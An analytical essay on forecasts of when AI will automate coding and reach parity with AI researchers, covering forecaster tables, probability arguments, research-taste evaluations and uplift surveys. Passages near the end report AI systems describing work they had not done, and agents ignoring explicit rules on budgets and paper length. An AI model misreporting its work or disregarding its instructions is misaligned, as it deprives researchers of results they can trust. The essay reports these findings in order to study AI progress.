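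The full model's median uplift at the automated coder milestone is also 32. In this simplified picture, the engineers would then be doing only the hardest tenth of the tasks. To count as an automated coder, AI must be able to do those tasks too, but it needs to reach only about 1/32 of the engineers' pace on them. Working alone, it could then match what the engineers used to achieve without AI by putting nearly all its effort into those tasks.

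This is why dismissing the engineers on the day the milestone arrives would still cut the company's coding output by about 97%. To match the engineers at the hardest tasks, AI would have to become 32 times as productive at those tasks as it is that day. Even then, the company's coding output would be roughly twice as high with the engineers as without them.

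## What dates and what order do forecasters give?

Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast when the automated coder will arrive, and Cotra forecasts when parity will. Of these forecasters, only Greenblatt has given probabilities for both. The table also includes some related milestones, because they limit when the main two can arrive. For example, a superhuman AI researcher must also be an automated coder, so nobody can consistently expect the researcher before the coder.

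| Milestone | Forecaster | Time of forecast | Forecast | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Jurkovic | April 2025 | median 2028 | allows for geopolitics and the economy |
| Superhuman coder | Lifland | April 2025 | median 2030 | allows for geopolitics and the economy |
| Superhuman coder | FutureSearch | April 2025 | median 2033 | allows for geopolitics and the economy |
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo | December 2025 | median late 2029 | unclear about slowdowns |
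| Automated coder | Lifland | December 2025 | median early 2032 | unclear about slowdowns |
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo | 2 April 2026 | median mid-2028 | unclear about slowdowns |
| Automated coder | Lifland | 2 April 2026 | median mid-2030 | unclear about slowdowns |
| Automated coder | Halstead | 16 August 2026 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | progress as fast as is technically feasible |
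| AI R&D parity | Cotra | early 2026 | median early 2030 | – |
| AI R&D parity | Greenblatt | March 2026 | 30% by end of 2028, median early 2031 | ordinary regulation, no aggressive slowdown |
| Full automation of AI R&D | Greenblatt | March 2026 | about 26% by end of 2028 | ordinary regulation, no aggressive slowdown |
| AI that trains its own successor | Clark | May 2026 | 30% by 2027, about 60% by end of 2028 | – |
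| Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo | August 2026 | 50% before 2029 | progress as fast as is technically feasible |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | likely in 2027 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |

Cotra's median comes from Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research, in which he treats her definition of parity as comparable to his. Clark's figures, from The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026), are much higher than Greenblatt's for parity, perhaps partly because Clark sets no minimum speed for the AI.

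Only forecasts of both milestones by the same person can show which one that person expects first. Comparing one person's coding date with another's parity date is poor evidence of the order, and the result depends on whose dates are compared. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was more than a year before Cotra's median for parity, but Lifland's median for the automated coder was a few months after it. Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about how fast AI is progressing in general, which shifts their dates for every milestone.

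The forecasts also differ in what they assume about slowdowns. Greenblatt's mostly ignore the chance that governments will act aggressively to slow AI down, which he says may be a mistake. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in August 2026 that it had never been clear about this. Its published documentation implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of its forecasters were explicitly assuming there would be none. It now forecasts what happens if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. A forecaster who expected governments to slow AI down would need to give later dates for what actually happens.

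### How the coding dates moved

In April 2025, Jurkovic's range for the arrival of the superhuman coder ran from 2026 to 2040, and Lifland's ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. The Alignment Forum version of their forecast, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* (2025), notes that 2027 was among the most likely years in every model-based forecast. This is compatible with medians of 2028 to 2033, because the most likely year usually comes before the median when a milestone might arrive soon but could also take decades.

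Lifland's model gave a date of December 2028 for the superhuman coder. He moved his own median to 2030 because he suspected the model had flaws he didn't know about, and in August 2026 he thought the later date looked more accurate. He still adds time for unknown flaws, but less than before because the newer model has been tested more. He also adds a little time because a shortage of training data might slow progress.

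The December 2025 model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier one, according to the AI Futures Project. By April, about half of that delay had gone. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave four main reasons:

- METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements.
- They added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- They shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland).
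- Kokotajlo reduced the 80% time horizon that he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The last change is to what the milestone requires, which nobody can measure directly. Reducing this requirement threefold saves about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months if each doubling takes four months. It saves less time on Kokotajlo's accelerating trend, because the last doublings are the quickest.

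The dates moved only slightly in August, although Lifland and colleagues had switched to uplift as their main evidence. Kokotajlo also compared actual events with the *AI 2027* scenario, which begins in April 2025. The calculation places the scenario's automated coder 21 months later, at the start of 2027. If the world moves at 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder takes 28 months and arrives in about August 2027, while at 60% it takes 35 months and arrives in about March 2028.

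The group had put the pace at roughly 65% in April, but by August its estimates ranged from 70% to 90%. Individual predictions also varied widely in accuracy, which a single percentage doesn't show. The scenario's account of coding in early 2026 had been close, but its prediction that China would by now have consolidated its AI projects appeared to be wrong. Kokotajlo gave this method little weight and moved his forecast forward by only one month because of it.

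Halstead made his first forecast in August. The model gave him probabilities of 70% for an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He found these too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%.

### Greenblatt's two curves

Greenblatt's forecasts also moved earlier. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. He had thought there was a reasonable case for a much larger jump that year, but it hadn't happened. In his 2026 update, he raised his probability of full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028 from about 15% to about 26%, mainly because AI had become far better than he expected at huge programming tasks that are easy to check.

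He doesn't regard these numbers as stable, and his timelines had lengthened in the week before he published them. He gives precise figures anyway because he thinks rounding them to the nearest 5% or 10% would make them slightly worse.

Greenblatt's median for parity is early 2031. He has said his view on the automated coder is close to Lifland's but somewhat earlier. Lifland's median in April was mid-2030, so Greenblatt's was probably in the first half of 2030 or a little before, perhaps a year earlier than his median for parity. His chart also puts the automated coder ahead in every year.

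The definitions alone don't explain this order, which puzzled the reader who expected parity first. Greenblatt had already given a likely reason in the essay, where he says that AI's judgement is improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks.

### What can two curves show about the order?

Even if the automated coder's curve is higher in every year, parity could still come first. But the gap between the curves in any year is a lower limit on the chance that the automated coder comes first.

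Suppose a forecaster gives the automated coder a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 and parity a 35% chance. Parity can have arrived in at most 35 of the 50 percentage points in which there is an automated coder. In the other 15, the automated coder has arrived and parity hasn't. The forecaster must therefore think there is at least a 15% chance that the automated coder comes first. In general, if F(t) is the chance that a milestone has arrived by time t,

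P(automated coder first) ≥ the largest value of F_coder(t) − F_parity(t).

If the curves are never more than 15 points apart, they don't show which milestone comes first in the remaining 85% of cases. Here is an extreme example with five equally likely scenarios.

| Scenario | Automated coder | Parity | First to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2029 | 2028 | parity |
| 2 | 2030 | 2029 | parity |
| 3 | 2031 | 2030 | parity |
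| 4 | 2032 | 2031 | parity |
| 5 | 2027 | 2032 | automated coder |

The automated coder has a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and parity has none. By the end of 2028 and each later year, the two are equally likely to have arrived. A chart like Greenblatt's would therefore never show the automated coder behind, and both medians are 2030. Yet parity comes first in four of the five scenarios. In the fifth, AI learns to code early and then takes years to become a good researcher, and that early arrival keeps the automated coder's probability from falling below parity's.

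Greenblatt probably doesn't hold such an odd combination of beliefs. His remarks about judgement suggest that he expects the automated coder first in most cases, though the curves alone would support this inference only weakly. A forecaster could settle the matter by publishing the chance that parity comes first.

### When curves cross

The probability curves for two milestones can also cross, so that one milestone is more likely to arrive early but less likely to have arrived by some later date. This happens in Greenblatt's forecasts for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) and for parity in industry and warfare. TED-AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Parity in industry and warfare requires AI and robots to be worth more than people in everything needed to maintain and improve the AI supply chain and to win wars. Greenblatt's median for this second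 milestone is late 2034, close to his median for TED-AI.

A reader asked why TED-AI was more likely than parity in industry and warfare in the earlier years but less likely later. Greenblatt replied that parity in industry and warfare needs a great many robots but less capable AI. If AI progress accelerates sharply, TED-AI may arrive before there is time to build the robots. If progress is slower, companies and armies may have plenty of good robots before AI matches the best human experts.

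To see how this makes the curves cross, suppose there are only two possibilities. In a fast world, TED-AI arrives in 2029 and parity in industry and warfare in 2030. In a slow world, parity in industry and warfare arrives in 2034 and TED-AI in 2036. A forecaster who gives the fast world a 40% chance would publish these figures:

| By the end of | TED-AI | Parity in industry and warfare |
|---|---|---|
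| 2029 | 40% | 0% |
| 2030 | 40% | 40% |
| 2034 | 40% | 100% |
| 2036 | 100% | 100% |

The forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that TED-AI comes before parity in industry and warfare. The medians alone don't show this, because they are 2036 for TED-AI and 2034 for parity. If the forecaster raised the chance of the fast world to 60% and changed nothing about either world, the medians would become 2029 for TED-AI and 2030 for parity, reversing their order.

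The same could happen with the automated coder and AI R&D parity. A forecaster might expect the automated coder to come first if progress is fast, but expect parity to come first if progress is slow, because AI could get stuck on a few awkward programming tasks for years. The two medians would then mostly reflect whether the forecaster thinks fast or slow progress is more likely.

### Gaps between medians

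Greenblatt's medians for AI R&D parity and TED-AI are 3.5 years apart, but he expects a typical wait of about 1.75 years between them. The figures differ partly because long delays add up, and partly because the 1.75 years applies only if parity arrives before 2035. Greenblatt thinks an early arrival goes with faster progress afterwards, so leaving out late arrivals also leaves out many of the long waits. If parity came in mid-2028, he would expect an even shorter wait.

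The gap between his medians for the automated coder and parity may be misleading for both reasons. Parity might also come first, which would make the wait between them negative. If the automated coder arrives two years before parity in half of a forecaster's scenarios and one year after it in the other half, its average lead is six months, which doesn't occur in any of the scenarios.

### The November 2026 update

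On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. Kokotajlo had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. They also gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which they describe as able to automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028.

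METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. AI alone would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the 0.9 gain is roughly 0.7. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

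They then estimated the date of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its R&D is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
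| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The similar dates are only partly independent, because the methods share much of their evidence. METR's estimate and Anthropic's own figures both describe Anthropic, so an error in measuring its acceleration would affect several rows. Davidson's model applies only if software improvements can keep accelerating without more chips, which is one of the main points in dispute. The reported uplift may also be too high if staff overestimate how much AI helps them.

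The February date comes from a different calculation. The forecasters ran the existing model many times and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. Those simulations use combinations of settings that the forecasters had considered very unlikely. If METR's estimate is correct, the right settings may be among those unlikely ones, or the model's equations may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons the model failed but reached no firm conclusions. When they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the forecast became later because the remaining simulations had slower growth.

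Mowshowitz agreed that timelines should shorten, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Without an effort to slow AI down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also argued that the evidence shouldn't have changed people's minds so suddenly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) notes that Anthropic had already estimated at least a 1.5-fold speed-up six weeks before METR's report.

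According to the same post, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold during 2026. If METR is right, his March forecasts for parity are probably too late by his own reasoning. Cotra's median also predates the report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her saying that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. But she called for far more and better evidence, and Anthropic had redacted the most important data from METR's report. The magazine found that even people who worry about AI takeover mostly expected the most extreme dangers in a few years, not months.

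Ramez Naam makes a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), arguing that forecasts built on benchmarks greatly overstate the length of tasks AI can complete in real research. Using data from inside OpenAI, he finds that the length of tasks AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. This is a strong reason to distrust dates for the automated coder that rely on time horizons. It is a weaker objection to the November update, which relies mostly on how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because the company hadn't published enough detail, and its progress may have differed from OpenAI's.

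Anyone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 must also expect an automated coder by the end of that year, and almost certainly parity as well. The update therefore brings both milestones much closer. It doesn't establish which comes first, but it makes the usual order less certain. In the typical simulation that matched METR's estimate, AI already had as much research taste as the median researcher in September 2026. If its coding had not yet caught up with the engineers' by then, and its taste kept improving, parity would come first under the simple formula that multiplies coding by taste. Kokotajlo's settings from December 2025 implied that the automated coder would come first.

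## Is AI learning to code faster than it is learning to judge research?

The usual order holds if AI can code as well as a company's engineers before it can judge research as well as the company's researchers. There was good reason to expect this in early 2026. Evaluations from the second half of the year make it less certain, because the best models now choose experiments at least as well as human experts on small research problems with a clear score. They do much worse on open-ended research, but some coding work is also hard to score.

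### Months of software and days of research

In early 2026, Greenblatt tested AI agents on both programming and AI R&D, using the same software to direct them. He judged that the agents did 3 to 12 months of useful work on the two huge programming projects. He also gave them a hard AI R&D task, improving something that people had already optimised well, and estimated their progress at between a few days and a bit over a week of a strong professional's time. By these estimates, the agents achieved roughly 10 to 80 times as much on the programming projects, measured in human working time.

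In his essay for Redwood Research, he doesn't say what the projects were. One produced a program that beat or nearly beat a large commercial product in some respects, though it had bugs and lacked some features. The other looked likely to end up impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source alternative. On the research task, the agents were poor at finding ideas, choosing which to pursue and dividing their time between them. They mostly made small adjustments and wasted time waiting for runs to finish.

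The comparison is rough, since it includes only one research task and Greenblatt estimated all the amounts himself. The software projects also had more easy work left than the research task, which involved a system that experts had already optimised. Measuring progress by how long a professional would take to make it corrects for some of this, because a professional would also make slow progress on the research task.

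Greenblatt attributes the gap to AI's ability to test and correct its own code as it works. When results are easy to check, a company can also train a model on such tasks by rewarding results that pass, but he thinks the checking during the task matters more. He sees a large drop in performance between tasks that AI can check for itself and tasks that only the company can check, and a smaller drop between those and tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

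The software projects therefore make AI look better at coding than it generally is. Greenblatt estimates that AI's 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long on easily checked programming that needs few new ideas as on METR's tasks. On random tasks from inside AI companies, he thinks it is only a half to a third as long as on METR's, so the horizon is 40 to 60 times as long on the kind of software he tested as on ordinary company work. He says only a small part of AI R&D is as easy to check as his projects were. The clearest examples are writing a faster version of a precisely specified experiment, building simple internal tools and trying out prompts against a benchmark that is cheap to run.

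He also suggests why taste might improve more slowly than AI's general ability to carry out tasks. He thinks a model acquires taste either by practising in a field or through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Taste from one field doesn't carry over well to others, so where companies can't easily set up practice, it depends on pretraining. He guesses that pretraining is improving two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If he is right, taste should improve faster when companies scale up pretraining or start training models on research choices. He expected pretraining to advance unusually fast in 2026 and thought the gap might shrink rapidly.

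### Is a big project just many small ones?

A commenter on Greenblatt's essay objected that the size of his software projects exaggerates how much long-range skill they require. If the task is to copy an existing program and there is a full set of tests, a worker can pick one failing test, look at how the original program behaves, fix the code and rerun the tests to check that nothing else broke. Someone new to the project could do this in a few days, so a large crowd of newcomers could eventually finish the whole program.

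The commenter proposed measuring a project by the shortest time each member of such a crowd would have to work on it. On that measure, Greenblatt's projects might be tasks of a few days or a week, even though one person working alone would need years to do them. The commenter expected the crowd's program to have the same faults as programs written by AI, with many mistakes in whatever the tests didn't cover and code that was hard to maintain. If the objection is right, AI will also be much less impressive on work that is hard to divide among many people.

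Greenblatt broadly agreed and thought the horizon on this measure was reasonably likely to be only a few days. He pointed out that he hadn't assumed unlimited AI labour, since his estimates limit the AI's budget to between 1% and 100% of what people would cost. He also argued that a short horizon on the new measure could have large effects. He thinks an AI could speed up AI R&D a lot if it could replace a team whose members each leave after a week, where the team may use up to 100 times the normal amount of labour. He thinks an AI with an ordinary one-week horizon would matter much less.

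He added that AI may soon be better than people at working in relays, because it is good at leaving notes for other copies of itself and absorbing a project's written records. The commenter accepted that the effects could be large, but expected such AI to be weaker at learning on the job and to need close human involvement for longer.

If the commenter is right, Greenblatt's projects are weaker evidence that the automated coder is near. Some of an AI company's software is hard to build piece by piece, such as programs that coordinate many machines, and an AI working without human engineers would have to build that software too. But the objection is little reason to expect parity first. A research programme is also hard to split among people who each know only a small part of it, because the choice of the next experiment depends on the results of all the earlier ones.

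### Agents that do the whole project

Most tests of AI research give the agent a number to improve, but in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents open-ended questions. These were the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to write their own papers, which the original authors then reviewed.

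The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the authors rejected both papers. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes what went wrong, based on more than a hundred hours of reading the agents' logs. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. When AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, the agents added caveats to their findings and carried on. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

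This pattern would put the automated coder first, but the evidence is thin. The study covers two papers, and a conference paper takes far less engineering than an AI company's codebase. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The team acknowledges that it is known for its scepticism of explosive AI progress, and says it recruited collaborators with other views to reduce the bias. Those collaborators disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or became stuck on an early idea and couldn't make use of criticism. Better instructions or better software for directing the agents might fix the second problem.

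Automated researchers have done much better when a score shows them whether an idea works. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude agents tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models. These included deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying prompts written to get round safety rules. The agents had to find extra training that improved a model's behaviour without making it less capable.

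They found fixes for all ten. In Anthropic's technical write-up, a method's score is the share of the gap it closes between the model's original result and a perfect one. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers. The best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen, in simulated conversations with hostile users, and on models more than four times as large as the ones in the experiment.

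The unseen tests make it less likely that the agents had just learned to satisfy a particular benchmark. But Anthropic attributes the 85% to iterative testing and describes the human side of the comparison as "ideas from experienced researchers". The agents may therefore have won more by trying things and measuring the results than by having better initial ideas. That wouldn't matter for parity if most AI R&D could proceed the same way. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment could also run tests, but they had no reliable measure of whether they were getting closer to an answer.

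### Has research taste already caught up?

The strongest evidence on taste comes from P-Zero Research, an AI evaluation organisation. Its preliminary result, which the AI Futures Project had seen by August 2026, put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on tasks with checkable answers. The full evaluation followed in October. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with experts on eight new AI research problems, including choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts.

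The evaluation separates research taste from coding. The model under test acts as the researcher, describing each experiment in words and never writing the code for it. A second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiment and reports the results without interpreting them. A monitor rejects descriptions so vague that the second AI would have to make research decisions. After seeing the results, the researcher chooses the next experiment, and it continues until it has used 40 hours of computing on a single H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips.

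Human experts worked with the same coder and the same budget. P-Zero recruited 24 people who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It paid each to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the human standard.

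Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by the computing time needed to reach a given score. If the best expert needs 40 hours and a model needs 20, the model has twice the expert's taste. The table gives this measure for six of the models, along with the quality of their final results.

| Model | Taste (best expert = 1) | 95% confidence interval | Final result (best expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
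| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.24–0.85 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |

Of these six, only Opus 5.5 is clearly above the experts. The intervals are wide because there are only eight problems, and a model can have a very large lead on one and none on another. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's figure. They find that taste on these problems has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the final results has doubled at a steady rate throughout, about every 14.6 months.

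The two trends are compatible if the last improvements to a solution take most of the time. An expert might spend the second half of the budget raising a score by a few per cent, so a slightly better model could pass the expert's final score in half the time. This is why Opus 5.5 has a 2.3-fold advantage even though its final result is only 14% better than the expert's. The AI Futures Model treats taste as a multiplier on the value of experiments, so the measure based on computing time is the one that fits it.

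Greenblatt's pessimism about taste was reasonable when he wrote, because he was working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which have 0.12 and 0.40 of the best expert's taste on this measure. Older models in the evaluation also had the habit of making small adjustments, and often just varied the settings of their first working solution. But in March 2026 he thought AI would need at least several years, at the current rate of progress, to match top experts in using expensive resources efficiently, and AI matched them within the year, at least on cheap experiments.

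Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 do the experiments by itself, writing its own code, and measured its taste at 0.80, about the same as with a separate coder. The experts it competed with had an AI to write their code, but the definition of parity compares AI with people who have no such help. Opus 4.8 alone was therefore probably worth more than a typical expert without AI on these small problems.

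In the AI Futures Project's August update, Halstead took the preliminary result as a sign that human-level coding was also nearer, but the evidence for that is indirect. If AI's research taste is a year ahead of a forecaster's expectations, its coding may be ahead too, though probably by less than a year. The result therefore brings both milestones forward, narrows the gap between them, and may even reverse their order.

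The group changed its model only slightly. Lifland raised his estimate of how fast taste improves with AI's general capability from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, and Kokotajlo left his at 3. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that their data would justify a much bigger change. In their data, taste doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with about every 8 points under Kokotajlo's settings. With their figure, the share of simulations in which better taste alone keeps progress accelerating rises from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. The change mainly shortens the period after the automated coder arrives, so it doesn't show which milestone comes first.

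### What do checkable problems leave out?

Each problem in this evaluation comes with a measure of success, and the researcher can usually find out within minutes how good a solution is. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per attempt, so each used less than two hours of computing on average. A bad choice wasted an hour or two of computing, far less than an AI company would waste on a bad choice about a full-scale training run.

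Researchers at the frontier also have to decide how to measure progress. To test models on this, Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four problems, in which they told the model that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Opus 5's taste fell from 1.12 to 0.54 on these problems, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few problems, neither drop is statistically significant. Both models sensibly built their own tests, but Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

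The human experts never attempted the messy versions, so these figures compare a model that couldn't see its score with people who could. A fair comparison would probably favour the models more. If Opus 5.5's taste also fell by half, it would still be about 1.1, roughly level with the best expert. Either milestone could then come first under the simple formula that multiplies coding by taste.

Models were also worse than people at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much a result varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another model that beat the expert standard, rarely repeated an experiment. This weakness does little harm when a separate test decides the final score, but it could misdirect a real research programme for months.

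Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They classified 540 of the solutions that models chose to submit and found that every component already existed in the literature. The same was true of the human experts, who mostly combined known methods, so this doesn't show that AI is less inventive than people. It does suggest that the problems reward skilful use of existing methods, so progress on them may be weak evidence of AI's ability to come up with new ones. This limitation is less serious if Clark is right that most AI research consists of such work.

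The largest omission is that a researcher in this evaluation never has to decide whether the problem is worth solving. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that their forecasts are too aggressive if that skill improves more slowly. The skill is hard to measure because nobody can easily find out what would have happened if a company had pursued a different direction. Anthropic's AI Safety Taste Evaluation instead asks models to compare research proposals and scores the models by how often they agree with experienced researchers, using cases where the researchers agree with one another. This shows whether a model shares the experts' preferences, but a model with better judgement than the experts would lose points when it disagreed with them.

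In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) show models a research goal and the results so far, then ask which direction to pursue next. They don't treat people's choices as correct. In some cases, models consistently depart from the human authors' choices, and different models tend to share some preferences. It is unknown whether those preferences are better or worse than the human authors'.

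Opus 4.8's results show how much these omissions could matter. The model came close to the best experts on P-Zero's problems, but the agents that used it failed on both NeurIPS questions. Differences in the software that directed the agents may explain part of this gap. But the simplest explanation is that choosing the next experiment towards a known goal is much easier for AI than deciding what a convincing answer would look like and when to abandon an approach, which parity also requires.

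### Coding has parts that tests miss

AI's lead in coding also looks smaller when people judge the code. In March 2026, METR published a study based on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI fixes reported problems in real software and automated tests grade the result. METR had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 changes by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Maintainers decide which changes an open-source project accepts. Nearly all the changes had passed the tests.

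Maintainers would have rejected about half of the models' changes that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. To estimate that inconsistency, METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. After this adjustment, the models' success rate was about 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standards than by the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other parts of the software or failed to fix the problem.

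The success rate by the maintainers' standards also rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the rate on the tests. METR considers this weak evidence, and the difference mostly disappears among models that were the best of their time. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The models had one attempt and couldn't respond to the reviewers as a human programmer would. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults.

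Even so, the study shows that some qualities of good code are as hard to score as research. The human-written fixes changed only about 17 lines on average, but an automated coder would have to maintain a company's entire codebase. Small faults that don't matter in one fix could make the software steadily harder to change. A company might tolerate ugly code if AI could still work with it, but not changes that keep breaking other parts of the software.

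AI may be no better at judging engineering than at judging research. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) gives results for 14 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions about which way to go at a decision point in a project. They averaged 58% for engineering and 51% for research on one type of question, and 36% for engineering and 51% for research on the other. AI's apparent lead in coding may therefore come mostly from how much of that work it can check. If so, the weak judgement that holds back parity could also delay the automated coder.

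In the AI Futures Project's update, Halstead finds it plausible that the automated coder won't arrive until AI has better "epistemics and alignment", meaning roughly that it forms more accurate beliefs about its work and more reliably does what people want. Greater technical skill might not make up for a lack of these qualities. Engineers gain less from an unreliable AI because they have to check everything it produces, so current measures of uplift already reflect the problem. But Halstead thinks uplift could grow more slowly later if reliability doesn't keep pace with technical skill.

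Most of the experiments show signs of this problem. Greenblatt's agents often stopped before finishing, and the agents in the NeurIPS experiment ignored explicit rules about how to divide their time and how long their papers could be. According to Inc. Russia, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found worse behaviour when they gave nine AI systems 15 open problems from physics, chemistry, materials science and quantum computing. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the requirements of the scientists who had set the problems. About 114 failed a check for scientific integrity, most often because the AI described work it hadn't done.

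These weren't AI research problems, and GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and one of the systems tested. Human scientists always agreed with its judgments of the research's direction, but agreed with its judgments of quality only about two thirds of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the best taste of the models in P-Zero's evaluation, was also tested, and only four of its 15 papers passed the integrity check.

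An AI that falsely reports having run a test would be a poor replacement for engineers, however well it codes. It would be a worse replacement for the whole technical staff, because no researchers would be left to catch a false result before it shaped the next experiment. If unreliability turns out to be the main obstacle, it will delay both milestones and will probably delay parity more.

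## How close is AI to each milestone on present measures?

Jacob Pfau, an AI safety researcher, asked forecasters how likely it was that AI had already become an automated coder. The question is reasonable because a company could pass this milestone without noticing. AI only has to match what its engineers would achieve without AI, and few engineers at AI companies still work that way.

Comparing AI with a company's engineers requires knowing how much coding each would get done without the other. Companies publish neither figure. Most of the available evidence is about uplift, which is how much AI multiplies the engineers' output. If uplift is 4, the engineers would produce a quarter of the company's present coding output without AI, so AI would have to produce a quarter without the engineers to match them. There is much less evidence on whether AI could do this.

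### How much faster do engineers work?

According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic surveyed 30 of its staff who used Claude Code, its programming tool, most heavily. Their median estimate of uplift with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 was 1.25. Seven months later, estimates from staff using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a similar result from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI.

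The rise from 1.25 to 4 is hard to interpret because the surveys covered different people and because the first figure is a median and the second a geometric mean, which gives more weight to very high answers. An earlier Anthropic survey found a 50% productivity gain among staff who used Claude for 60% of their work. About 27% of their work with Claude was on tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done, so part of the gain was extra work of uncertain value.

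People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In an early-2025 experiment, METR randomly decided which tasks open-source developers could use AI for, then compared how long the tasks took. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes part of this to their inexperience with AI, which wouldn't apply to Anthropic's staff.

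A later METR study estimated uplift at between 1.04 and 1.2. METR believes this is too low, because participants had to do some tasks without AI, and developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less likely to take part. Random assignment is the best way to measure uplift, but the more AI helps developers, the less willing they are to work without it. Kwa writes that this reluctance has since made such an experiment impossible.

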